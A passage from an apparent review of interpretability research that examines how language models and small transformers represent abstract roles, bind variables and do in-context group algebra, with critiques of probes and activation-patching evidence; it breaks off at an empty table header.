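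2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each complete example and copy its role. The activation at the end of the prompt now predicts role A for the next word.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, use the predicted role as a pointer. They attend to the word with role A in the unfinished example and copy "ks".

An ordinary induction head could not solve the task by matching words, because "ixe" has not occurred before. The retrieval step works only if "ks" already carries role A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a role vector, similar to a binding ID, to each word, but they don't test this assumption separately.

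### Changing the roles but not the words

To find heads that carry roles, the researchers paired texts like these:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The complete examples end with the same words in both texts, and the answer is also the same. The researchers copied a head's output at these last words, "iac" and "ptest", from the ABB text into the ABA text. If the head encodes only the word, nothing should change. If it encodes the role, the model should now treat the examples as ABB and favour "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both texts. The score for each head is

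(logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") after the patch − (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") before the patch

They ran the test in both directions and averaged the scores. Averaging matters most for patches at the end of the prompt, where the latest word differs between the two texts. A head that always suppresses the latest word would favour "ixe" in one direction and "ks" in the other, so its average score would be about zero.

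Patches at the last words of the examples had an effect in early layers, and patches at the end of the prompt had an effect in middle layers. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped "ks" and "ixe" in the unfinished example. Heads in later layers then carried the new answer. The attention patterns also fit the account. For instance, abstraction heads attend from the last word of an example to the first word under ABA and to the second under ABB.

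Individual heads had modest effects. The strongest abstraction heads scored about half a logit, which multiplies the odds of "ixe" over "ks" by about 1.6, and the strongest heads of the other two types scored about one logit. Each head therefore pushes the answer in the predicted direction, but the scores don't show that any head can change the answer alone. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did so only after nearly all the heads were gone. The model therefore needs the high-scoring heads for this task, but removing them doesn't show what they contribute.

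### What the heads store

Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' vectors across texts that varied words and roles separately. The table shows how strongly the similarities between vectors correlate with two ideal patterns, one where vectors are similar when the roles match and one where they are similar when the words match.

| Vector | Roles | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction heads, query | 0.30 | 0.41 |
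| Abstraction heads, key | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Abstraction heads, value | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Abstraction heads, output | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Induction heads, output | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads, query | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval heads, value | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval heads, output | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The overall change from words to roles and back to words matches the three predicted stages. The keys of the abstraction heads are a partial exception. They must encode the word for the head to recognise a repetition, but their similarities follow the roles more closely than the words.

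The outputs of the abstraction heads also retain some information about the word, so a decoder trained to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was tested on entirely different tokens. It was over 98% accurate for both abstraction and induction heads, which means the pattern can be decoded without relying on particular tokens.

It is less clear what that information is, because "the rule is ABA", "the next role is A" and "the answer is the first word of its example" are always true together in this task. A decoder for one therefore also decodes the other two. Longer rules could separate the first two. For example, AABA and ABBA are different rules that both end in A, so a head that predicts the next role should produce similar outputs for them, while a head that identifies the rule should not.

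Yang and colleagues used four-word rules, such as AABA and ABCB, to find out what determines where induction heads attend. The queries and keys correlated more strongly with a word's position in its example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the role of the word before it (0.33 and 0.29). These heads therefore seem to use position to find the symbol they copy.

These induction heads are also largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which summarise a task from its examples and can make a model perform it. Across all heads, the two scores had a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.11 for the score that identifies ordinary induction heads. A function vector for "copy the first word" would explain the patching results about as well as a predicted variable A.

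### How far the account extends

The researchers repeated the patching in 12 more models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had heads of all three types in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no abstraction heads. They still had heads that passed the test for symbolic induction, so a head can pass that test even when patching finds hardly any abstraction heads to produce the symbols it is supposed to copy.

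Yang and colleagues found three similar stages in analogies, but often in different heads. In one verbal analogy, the prompt gives "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave", and the model must complete "energetic :" with "idle". "Idle" doesn't occur in the prompt, so no head can copy it, and the late heads must be doing something other than the retrieval described for "ks".

No published work seems to rebut the three-stage account, but other work limits how widely it might apply. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes models' ability to predict repeating structures to induction heads that learn from the context which tokens to attend to. The explanation doesn't cover abstract relations among new tokens, which the paper leaves for future work.

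*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday situations. For example, if Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of him, and the same is true of a painting. People were right in 64% of cases about distant places such as cities and in 58% about nearby objects such as paintings. Some neurons in the models responded to the abstract structure and others to the content. The content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the models' agreement with people.

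This result is compatible with the three stages, because using random tokens removes the content that could help or mislead a model. Agreement with people is also different from accuracy. GPT-5.2 was right in 87% of cases and people in 71%, but some weaker models matched people's answers more closely. Abstract mechanisms could matter more in the cases that people get wrong. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the models implement symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them.

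### Models trained only on the rules

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Zixuan Li and Taylor Webb trained small networks from scratch on a shorter version of the task. Each input is one complete example followed by a two-token query. For "fox jar fox sun cup", the answer is "sun". Their main model has the same design as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads.

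Three heads in the model's first layer behaved like the abstraction heads of pretrained models. They attended from the third token to the matching earlier token, and their outputs were similar for texts with the same rule, regardless of the tokens. Patching their outputs also had the expected effect. Size and design therefore don't explain why the released GPT-2 models lacked abstraction heads. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) similarly reports that a model with only two layers can learn and complete abstract templates.

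### A probe trained on one rule and tested on the other

Li and Webb used linear probes to find out what the activation at the end of the query represents in each layer. The query always consisted of the same two tokens, in either order. Call them "sun" and "cup":

| Rule | Query | Does "sun" fill role A? | Is "sun" the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | sun cup | yes | yes |
| ABA | cup sun | no | no |
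| ABB | sun cup | yes | no |
| ABB | cup sun | no | yes |

The researchers trained a probe on ABA texts to predict whether "sun" is the answer. It can succeed by reading either the role of "sun" or the answer, because the two always agree under ABA. They then tested it on ABB texts, where the two never agree. If the probe reads the role, it will score 100% for the role and 0% for the answer on these texts, so the 0% is as informative as the 100%. A probe that had learned neither would score about 50% on both.

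They also trained probes on ABB and tested them on ABA, then averaged the results:

| Layers | Correct about the role | Correct about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7 to 11 | 0% | 100% |

The two labels are opposites in the test texts, so each row adds up to 100% and the two columns contain the same measurement.

Li and Webb conclude that the early layers represent roles abstractly and the later layers represent the answer. The conclusion about the early layers goes too far. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the query, which is either "sun" or "cup". If the token is "cup", "sun" must fill role A. The probe could therefore score 100% just by identifying the token, probably even in an untrained network. In Li and Webb's own principal component analysis, early activations cluster by token, regardless of the rule.

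The later layers are more informative. When the last token is "cup", the answer is "sun" under ABA and "cup" under ABB, so a probe can read the answer under both rules only if the model has combined the query with the rule. The third token of the example provides better evidence for abstract roles, because the researchers varied its role independently of the word.

### A rotation instead of retrieval

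The small transformers did not develop induction heads and retrieval heads to apply the rule. Li and Webb propose that the model gathers both query tokens at the last position, keeps them in separate subspaces, and rotates these subspaces when the rule requires it.

A simplified version uses one number for each token. Let the activation be (a, b), where a stands for the token in role A and b for the token in role B, and let the output layer read only the second number. Under ABB, the model leaves the activation alone and outputs b. Under ABA, it rotates the activation by a quarter turn:

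(a, b) → (−b, a)

The second number is now a. Both tokens are already at the last position, so no attention head has to fetch the chosen one. In the account of pretrained models, by contrast, the token stays at its original position until a retrieval head copies it.

The evidence for the rotation is a plot of the activations in all layers on shared principal components. The activations follow an arc from layer to layer, and by the final layer they are separated according to the correct answer. Such an arc could also appear if later layers wrote the answer in a new direction while the old information faded. Li and Webb say only that the plot is consistent with a nearly linear rotation, and they report no intervention that reverses the rotation.

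If the proposal is right, two kinds of model infer the rule with the same type of head but apply it with different algorithms. Finding abstraction heads in a new model would therefore not show which algorithm the model uses to apply the rule. Changing the role at the third token wouldn't show this either, because both algorithms depend on that role and would switch to the other answer.

Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads may develop only with more varied rules and more uncertainty about the rule. Each of their prompts also contains only one example, so an induction head would have no others to combine it with.

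### Swapping the role

To measure how strongly a model depends on a shared representation of roles, Li and Webb average the activation at the third token over many ABA texts, which gives ê_A, and over many ABB texts, which gives ê_B. In a new ABA text, they change the activation z at the third token to

z − ê_A + ê_B

and in an ABB text they exchange the two averages. They use each pair of tokens in both orders, so the third token is "fox" as often as "jar" under each rule. The words cancel out of the difference, as names and countries did in the original binding ID experiments.

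The flip rate is the share of test texts in which the edited model gives the answer that the opposite rule would require. If an edit only erased the rule, the model would choose between the two query tokens at random, and the flip rate would be about 50%. A rate near 100% therefore shows that the edit supplies the other role, while a rate of 40% could come from damage alone. The researchers edit every layer at once, and the residual stream carries earlier edits forward, so the total change may be larger than the natural difference between roles.

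They varied the training data in four ways:

| What they varied | Least diverse data | Most diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training texts | 200 texts: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | all tokens: near 0% | no tokens: 98% |

The first row is unsurprising because models trained on 200 texts failed on new texts, so they had no general rule to swap. The examples also differ in length between the two-rule and ten-rule settings, going from three tokens to five, as in ABCBA. Training a model on two five-token rules would isolate the effect of the number of rules.

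### Right answers without a shared role vector

With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, the models solved new texts almost perfectly but had a flip rate of only 5%. Li and Webb attribute this to a non-symbolic solution based on simple token statistics.

A model that answers correctly must have information about the rule, even if the flip rate is low. Suppose it learned to detect repetition separately for each of the 100 tokens and represented each token's repetition along a different direction. The average over all tokens would contain only a hundredth of the change needed for "fox", so the edit would do almost nothing. Every activation would still encode the role, but in a form that doesn't transfer between tokens.

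The flip rate rose sharply in models with small vocabularies when training continued long after their accuracy had levelled off. The researchers compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. But these models could already generalise to new texts before the flip rate rose, so the change did not show up in their accuracy.

A model with two layers and two heads per layer skipped the early phase. With 50 tokens, its flip rate was 96% when its accuracy first converged, compared with 0% for the 12-layer model. The 12-layer model learned the task sooner, but took about 6.5 times as long to reach a high flip rate as high accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacks the capacity for the statistical solution.

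Tying tokens to roles makes another shortcut possible. If half the vocabulary appears only as A and the other half only as B, a model can identify the rule from the third token alone. For example, a model that has learned that "fox" is always an A token can tell that a sequence ending in "fox" is ABA without checking whether "fox" occurred before. All the models solved ordinary test texts, whatever the share of tied tokens. When the researchers reversed the roles of the tied tokens, models with a vocabulary of 100 and every token tied failed, while models with large vocabularies still answered correctly.

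According to the appendix, the researchers measured flip rates in this experiment on the reversed texts, using role vectors estimated from ordinary ones. The high accuracy and the low flip rate therefore come from different kinds of text. This makes the drop in flip rate from 98% to near zero less clear evidence that a model can solve the task without a shared role vector than the case of 100 tokens with no tied roles, where both measurements use ordinary texts.

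### A network without attention

Li and Webb next tested whether the role vectors depend on features of the transformer. In one version, they stopped sharing MLP weights between positions. In another, they used the same vector as query, key and value. Both reached a flip rate of 100%. Replacing the dot product in attention with a small network reduced the average flip rate to about 90%.

They then removed attention altogether. The resulting network, a plain MLP, receives all the token embeddings as one vector of 1,024 numbers and passes it through four blocks. It needed about 40,000 training steps to solve the task, twice as many as the transformer, but reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Its flip rate also fell as the share of tied tokens increased.

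This network has no separate activation for the third token, so the edit instead adds the average difference between ABA and ABB to the entire hidden vector. The flip rate of 100% therefore shows that the network represents the rule with a vector that works for new combinations of tokens, but it doesn't show that the network labels the third token with a role.

The MLP has no queries or keys to compare, so it can't find the repeated token the way abstraction heads do. Li and Webb don't establish how it finds the token. A perfect flip rate therefore doesn't show how a network inferred the rule, even if it shows that the network stores the rule in a reusable form.

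### Binding IDs in models trained from scratch

The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of entities and attributes. For example, after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall". The actual entities and attributes were arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the model could not have learned the answers in advance.

An ordinary induction head could solve this task by finding the earlier "Bob" and copying the next token. The flip test shows that the trained models also use information about the pair. Li and Webb computed one average activation at the query for cases where it named the first entity and another for cases where it named the second, then swapped the two averages. The model answered with the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases, even for held-out entities, and so did an MLP with eight blocks.

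The transformer's heads seem to work in two steps. Two heads in layer 0 carry information about the pair to the query, and then heads in layers 2 to 6 retrieve the attribute. To test the first step, the researchers took a head's output from "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and put it into "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The answer to both texts is "friendly", but if the head carries "first pair", its output should shift the model's answer to the second text towards "tall".

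The flip rate fell to 44% when each token could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. Both rates are below the 50% expected from guessing between the two attributes, so they don't show that these models had weaker binding IDs rather than a different solution.

The experiment reproduces only part of the original finding. Li and Webb changed the query, whereas Feng and Steinhardt changed the context. Li and Webb's edit shows that the query holds a pointer to a pair, but it does not show that an entity and its attribute share a label. As in the original experiments, the pointer could encode order of mention.

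## Algebra with symbols that have no fixed meaning

In the ABA task, random tokens took on roles, but the model only had to copy a word it had just read. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to calculate with letters that stand for something different in every text.

The calculations come from finite groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. It doesn't matter how a longer product is bracketed, one element (the identity) leaves every other element unchanged, and every element has an inverse that takes it back to the identity. The smallest group in the training data has three elements and works like adding 0, 1 and 2 on a clock with three hours. If k, b and f stand for 0, 1 and 2, this is the whole group:

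| | k | b | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **k** | k | b | f |
| **b** | b | f | k |
| **f** | f | k | b |

A text includes some of these results as facts, such as "bb=f, fk=f, bf=k", and the model must complete a line like "ff=" with "b". In the next text, b may stand for 0, so that "bb=b", while k belongs to a group of ten elements. An embedding is the fixed vector a model looks up for each token, so it can't encode what b stands for in a particular text. The model has to work that out from the facts.

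The main model has four layers with eight attention heads each. It learned from texts of 200 facts written with 16 letters, and a single text can mix facts from several groups. Some groups work like addition on a clock with three to ten hours. Others consist of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon, where order matters because turning a triangle and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on questions whose answer it couldn't copy from an earlier fact and on groups of eight elements that were absent from training.

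### When each number keeps its token

Networks solve such problems differently when every token always means the same number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Its embeddings place the numbers on circles, and it adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, where 2 is.

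The network uses five circles, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart out of 113. The score of a candidate answer c for a + b is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over these five values of k. A single circle would separate neighbouring candidates poorly. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number 0.998. With the five values the network uses and equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

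Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by editing the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the method beyond clocks to networks that learn other groups with fixed tokens, using matrices in place of angles.

Fixed tokens can also have a geometry that separates variables from values. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters, on triplets of symbols. Each triplet gives the values of three variables, a parent and two children, and each child tends to agree with the parent. Every variable can be plus or minus, so a set of triplets needs six symbols. After subtracting the average of the six embeddings, the researchers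 wrote each one as

embedding = variable term + value term + interaction

Any six vectors can be written this way, so the evidence comes from the main directions of variation in the embeddings. Each corresponds mostly to one type of difference, such as parent against children or plus against minus. Mohammadpour and Franke also moved the activation along a direction that encodes the model's evidence about the parent, and the predictions for the parent and the other child changed together, nearly as Bayes's rule requires. However, each symbol keeps the same variable and value throughout training. Unlike in the algebra task, the model can therefore store both in the embedding and doesn't have to bind anything in context.

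### Five algorithms as programs

Todd and colleagues first listed five ways to answer a question "xy=" and wrote a program for each:

- Verbatim copying finds an earlier "xy=z" and answers z.
- Commutative copying finds "yx=z" and answers z.
- Identity recognition finds a fact that reveals x or y as the identity, and answers the other letter.
- Closure-based cancellation lists the letters of the group and eliminates those that can't be the answer.
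- Associative composition chains facts together. If y = gh, for example, then xy = (xg)h.

Cancellation relies on the fact that combining p with two different elements never gives the same result. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "pe=" and the context contains these facts:

pf=p, ee=n, ae=f, pp=e, pn=f

The letters connected to p or e are p, e, f, a and n. The facts that start with p already have the results p, e and f, so "pe" can't equal any of these. The facts with e in second place have the results n and f, which also rules out n and leaves only a.

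The circular method gives the same answer. The facts fit a five-hour clock with f = 0, p = 1, e = 2, a = 3 and n = 4, so combining p and e gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is a. A model that answers "a" could therefore have eliminated letters or inferred their positions on a circle.

The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems the programs can solve. They ran the programs in the order listed and gave each one only the problems that the earlier ones couldn't solve. The table shows percentages averaged over texts of different lengths.

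| | Random texts | Texts where copying is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9 | – |
| Commutative copying | 12.1 | – |
| Identity recognition | 4.2 | 28.7 |
| Cancellation | 2.7 | 39.1 |
| Associative composition | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| All programs | 90.4 | 84.7 |
| Model's accuracy | 92.4 | 87.3 |

### Why matching totals are weak evidence

The totals are close, but coverage counts every problem the programs can solve, whether or not the model does anything similar. The programs and the model may also solve different problems. If the programs solve 84.7% and the model 87.3%, the overlap could be as low as 72% of all problems. The split between the programs also depends on the order in which they are applied, since more than one program can solve many of the problems.

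To tell the algorithms apart, Todd and colleagues built texts in which one algorithm works and simpler ones don't. For cancellation, they included every fact needed to eliminate the wrong letters and removed every fact that the model could copy. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

| Algorithm that works | 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
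| Commutative copying | 92 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Identity recognition | 94 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Cancellation | 57 | 97 | 92 | 76 |
| Associative composition | 65 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 40 |

The model doesn't run the associative program reliably, although this program contributes 16.9 points to the coverage of texts without copying. The other two programs cover only 67.8% of these texts, 19.5 points below the model's accuracy. So the close match between the three programs' coverage (84.7%) and the model's accuracy (87.3%) depends on an algorithm that the model has learned at best partially.

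Incomplete elimination may account for some of the difference. The cancellation program gets credit only if exactly one letter remains, but a model that narrows the choice to two letters and guesses will be right half the time. This would also help explain why the model outperforms the programs mainly on texts with few facts.

The decline in cancellation from 97% to 76% is odd for an exact algorithm. Missing facts can't be the cause, because even a group of ten needs at most 18 facts to eliminate every wrong letter. Training may do less to teach cancellation late in a text, because the model can copy the answer to about 90% of ordinary questions after 200 facts, compared with 45% after 50.

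### A head that copies wrong answers too

Next, the researchers took each attention head's output at the final equals sign in a text where copying works, patched it into a random text where copying doesn't work, and measured how much the probability of the first text's answer increased.

One head in the last layer, labeled 3.6, raised it by 0.91 on average, while no other head exceeded 0.08. The same head had an effect of 0.48 for commutative copying, again far more than any other. It attends to the answer in the exact fact when the text contains that fact, and to the answer in the reversed fact when only that one is available.

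The head promotes the letter it attends to, whether or not the reversed fact gives the right answer. In the groups of rotations and reflections, the letter it promoted most was the one it attended to most in 97% of the texts with a reversed fact, but that letter was correct in only 32.5% of them. When the researchers added a false fact, "kc=j", to a text that contained "kc=f", the head promoted both j and f.

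The published program for commutative copying has a similar flaw. It counts a problem as covered whenever the reversed fact is present, without comparing the answers, so the 12.1% may include problems on which the algorithm fails. The intervention showed what the head does in these cases, which the coverage figure could not.

### Two steps for the identity

If x is the identity, the answer to "xy=" is y. The model seems to reach it by promoting both letters in the question and then suppressing the identity. Head 3.1 promotes the two letters. Head 3.6, the copying head, attends to earlier facts that involve the identity and lowers that letter's score.

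Todd and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the output of the last attention layer at the equals sign. The first component separates questions that contain an identity from those that don't, regardless of the letters or the group. To test whether the model uses this direction, they added it to the activations for 5,000 questions without an identity. In 99.2% of cases, the model then answered with one of the two letters in the question, giving both letters nearly equal scores.

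The direction therefore means "the answer is in the question" but doesn't specify which letter is the identity. To supply that information, the researchers replaced a random fact with a false one that made one of the two letters look like the identity. With the added direction, the model chose the other letter in 96.1% of cases when the false identity came first in the question and in 79.6% when it came second. When they added the false fact but moved the activation away from the identity questions, the model gave the original, correct answer in 97% of cases.

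These results are strong because each edit changes a different part of the answer. The order of learning is also consistent with them. Early in training, the model already promotes both letters and gets about 50% of identity questions right, as it would by choosing between them at random. Its accuracy on these questions rises later, along with its accuracy on cancellation, which also requires suppressing letters.

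### Two sets for cancellation

Cancellation requires two sets, the letters in the group and the letters to eliminate. Todd and colleagues looked for a representation of each set in the output of the last attention layer. For each set, they trained a 16-dimensional subspace so that swapping the part of the output in that subspace between two texts would swap that set without changing the other.

Suppose the first text has the group {a, b, c} and eliminates a and b, so its answer is c. The second has the group {b, c, d} and eliminates b and c, so its answer is d. If the researchers copy only the group from the first text into the second, the model should start with {a, b, c} and eliminate b and c. It should answer "a", which is wrong for both texts. The edited activation is

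Wh₁ + (I − W)h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two texts, W keeps the part in the subspace and I − W keeps the rest.

The trained subspace produced the predicted answer in 99.8% of cases. A second subspace did nearly as well for the eliminated letters, but only after the researchers left out questions involving the identity. With those included, accuracy stayed at about 75%, which suggests that the model handles identity questions differently. The two subspaces aren't interchangeable, so they don't just provide general control over the answer.

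A probe for one letter on the first subspace predicts with 91% to 96% accuracy whether that letter is in the group, but it performs at chance for every other letter. Probes on the second subspace reach 77% to 87%. The probe directions for different letters are nearly perpendicular. Having 16 dimensions for 16 letters suggests that the subspaces store a set by recording separately whether each letter belongs to it.

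The sets can be recovered in new texts that assign the letters differently, but the code for one letter doesn't transfer to another. The role vectors in the ABA task, by contrast, work for many tokens. A separate switch for each letter is practical with a vocabulary of 16 but would be much less practical with thousands of words.

Todd and colleagues have only partial evidence of how the model fills the second set. Head 3.2 gives 74.4% of its attention to the results of facts that start with the same letter as the question, and lowers the scores of those results. Head 3.4 does the same for facts with the same second letter, with 57.1% of its attention. These two heads perform a form of the exclusion algorithm from the beginning of the report, so the model uses both exclusion and the lookup performed by the copying head.

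### Symbolic and geometric

Todd and colleagues conclude that models learn symbolic mechanisms when tokens have no fixed meaning, instead of the geometric mechanisms they learn when meanings are fixed. But the symbolic mechanisms also use directions and subspaces, so the two kinds differ in what their geometry represents. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, numbers lie on circles, the angle between two numbers encodes their difference, and the network adds by rotating. The switches for letters are all at about right angles to one another, so their directions alone don't encode arithmetic.

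Symbols without fixed meanings can't form a circle in the embeddings, but a model could still build one from context. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) describes a way to test this, using a prompt that makes unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" neighbours on a grid or ring defined only in the text. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that large language models can arrange meaningless tokens in a cycle or a branching tree when the context specifies one. The algebra model could do something similar in its middle layers, but Todd and colleagues don't report looking for circles there.

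The best evidence against a hidden circle comes from quasigroups. Every letter appears exactly once in each row and column of a quasigroup's table, so cancellation is valid, but the bracketing of a longer product can change the result. Bracketing never changes the result of adding angles, so adding angles can't reproduce a table where bracketing matters. The algebra model had not trained on quasigroups. Where copying was impossible, it answered at most 50% of quasigroup questions correctly, but on the questions that cancellation can solve it reached 100% after around 50 facts. Elimination predicts this difference. A circle could still help with questions about ordinary groups, especially the questions that the five programs don't explain.

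It is also uncertain how much of the contrast with modular addition comes from the changing letters. The two networks differ in size, training data and the number of groups they learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how different training settings can produce different circuits even on modular addition alone. For a closer comparison, one could train the same transformer on the same groups and vary only how often the letters change meaning.

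Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment with orderings in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. If Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen, then Leo is taller than Owen. A model can learn the rank of each familiar item and compare ranks, which they call the geometric strategy. For new items, it can use the algebraic strategy of following the stated relations step by step. They trained transformers on 100 conflicting orderings of the same items. The models did better on new items when all the orderings were equally common, and better on familiar items when a few orderings dominated. When the imbalance was moderate, the same models did well on both.

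Interventions could disrupt each strategy separately. Erasing the direction that encodes rank impaired direct answers about familiar items but left accuracy after step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Switching off the two heads that attended most to the relevant relations had the opposite effect. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, although the researchers had to switch off 32 heads instead of two.

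These models write out their intermediate steps, whereas the algebra model answers immediately, so the "algebraic" strategy isn't the same mechanism as cancellation. But the result suggests that a transformer that usually sees one assignment of letters, and occasionally a new one, might learn both circles and cancellation. If so, erasing the circles should reduce its accuracy mainly on the usual assignment, while switching off heads 3.2 and 3.4, or their equivalents, should affect mainly the new ones.

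## When a successful probe or intervention misleads

Most of the evidence so far consists of probes that read a property from activations and edits that change the answer as predicted. Either can succeed even if the model doesn't work the way the researcher thinks. The probe may have learned the task itself, the edit may have activated a pathway that the model never otherwise uses, or the method may be flexible enough to confirm almost any algorithm.

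### A probe that learns the task

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate. But the activations identify the word itself, so the probe could have learned from its training examples that "dog" is a noun, whether or not ELMo represents parts of speech.

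To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They called this a control task, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

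| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the large hidden layer can memorise nearly anything, so its extra tenth of a point is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have the higher accuracy only because words are easier to identify there.

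*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation in a way that the real task doesn't, because a word like "love" always has the same random tag but can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't help predict random tags, which is wrong because activations identify the word and the word determines the tag.

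Random labels for names would be a weak control for binding, because a name's attribute changes from text to text, so memorising it doesn't help. Order of mention is a more likely shortcut. Suppose the first attribute in a text belongs to Alice in 80% of cases and the second in 20%. A probe that only detects whether an attribute came first or second would identify Alice's attributes with 80% accuracy, without detecting any link to Alice.

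A control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) can be adapted to this problem. The paper's probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early activations succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random successful patch above a random failed one, and guessing gives 0.5.

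In the example with Alice, shuffling the owners separately among first and second attributes would leave the control probe at 80%, so only a probe that uses something besides order could score higher.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the property. That seems fair if the control covers the relevant shortcut. But even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. For example, the model didn't use the copies of a previous character's trait.

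### Readable before it affects the answer

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured this gap during training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The four task families were simple contrasts between answers, some with distracting cues or a misleading prior expectation. After 1,000 steps, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every model size, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The models' own answer scores improved much later, rising in the largest model from 0.524, close to guessing, to 0.909 at the last checkpoint.

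Xun then added a unit vector along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. Four of the other five edits pushed the answer the wrong way, all at checkpoints from the first 2,000 training steps. The only significant improvement, in the largest model at step 8,000, was gone by the next checkpoint.

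The result is a good warning against assuming that a readable direction can be used to control the model, but the experiment may have missed some effects. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. The added vector was therefore about 26 times the typical size at the first checkpoint and less than half of it at the last. Xun reports that other strengths made no difference. However, the largest effect of the standard edit anywhere was 0.016. The noise level in the two largest models was about twice that, so the measurement can't distinguish a small effect from none in those models.

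The probe's nearly perfect result after 1,000 training steps is also suspicious, because the models could hardly do the tasks at that point. The probe may have picked up a cue in the wording that even an untrained network's activations would preserve.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, obtained much larger effects with Pythia models on a binding task. They gave the models texts that pair entities with tasks, followed by distractor words and a prompt for one entity's task. When a model answered wrongly, they moved its activation away from the wrong answer and towards a different one, along a direction taken from a probe. The step was half as long as the activation. The table shows the percentage of errors this corrected.

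| Model and training step | Towards the right answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
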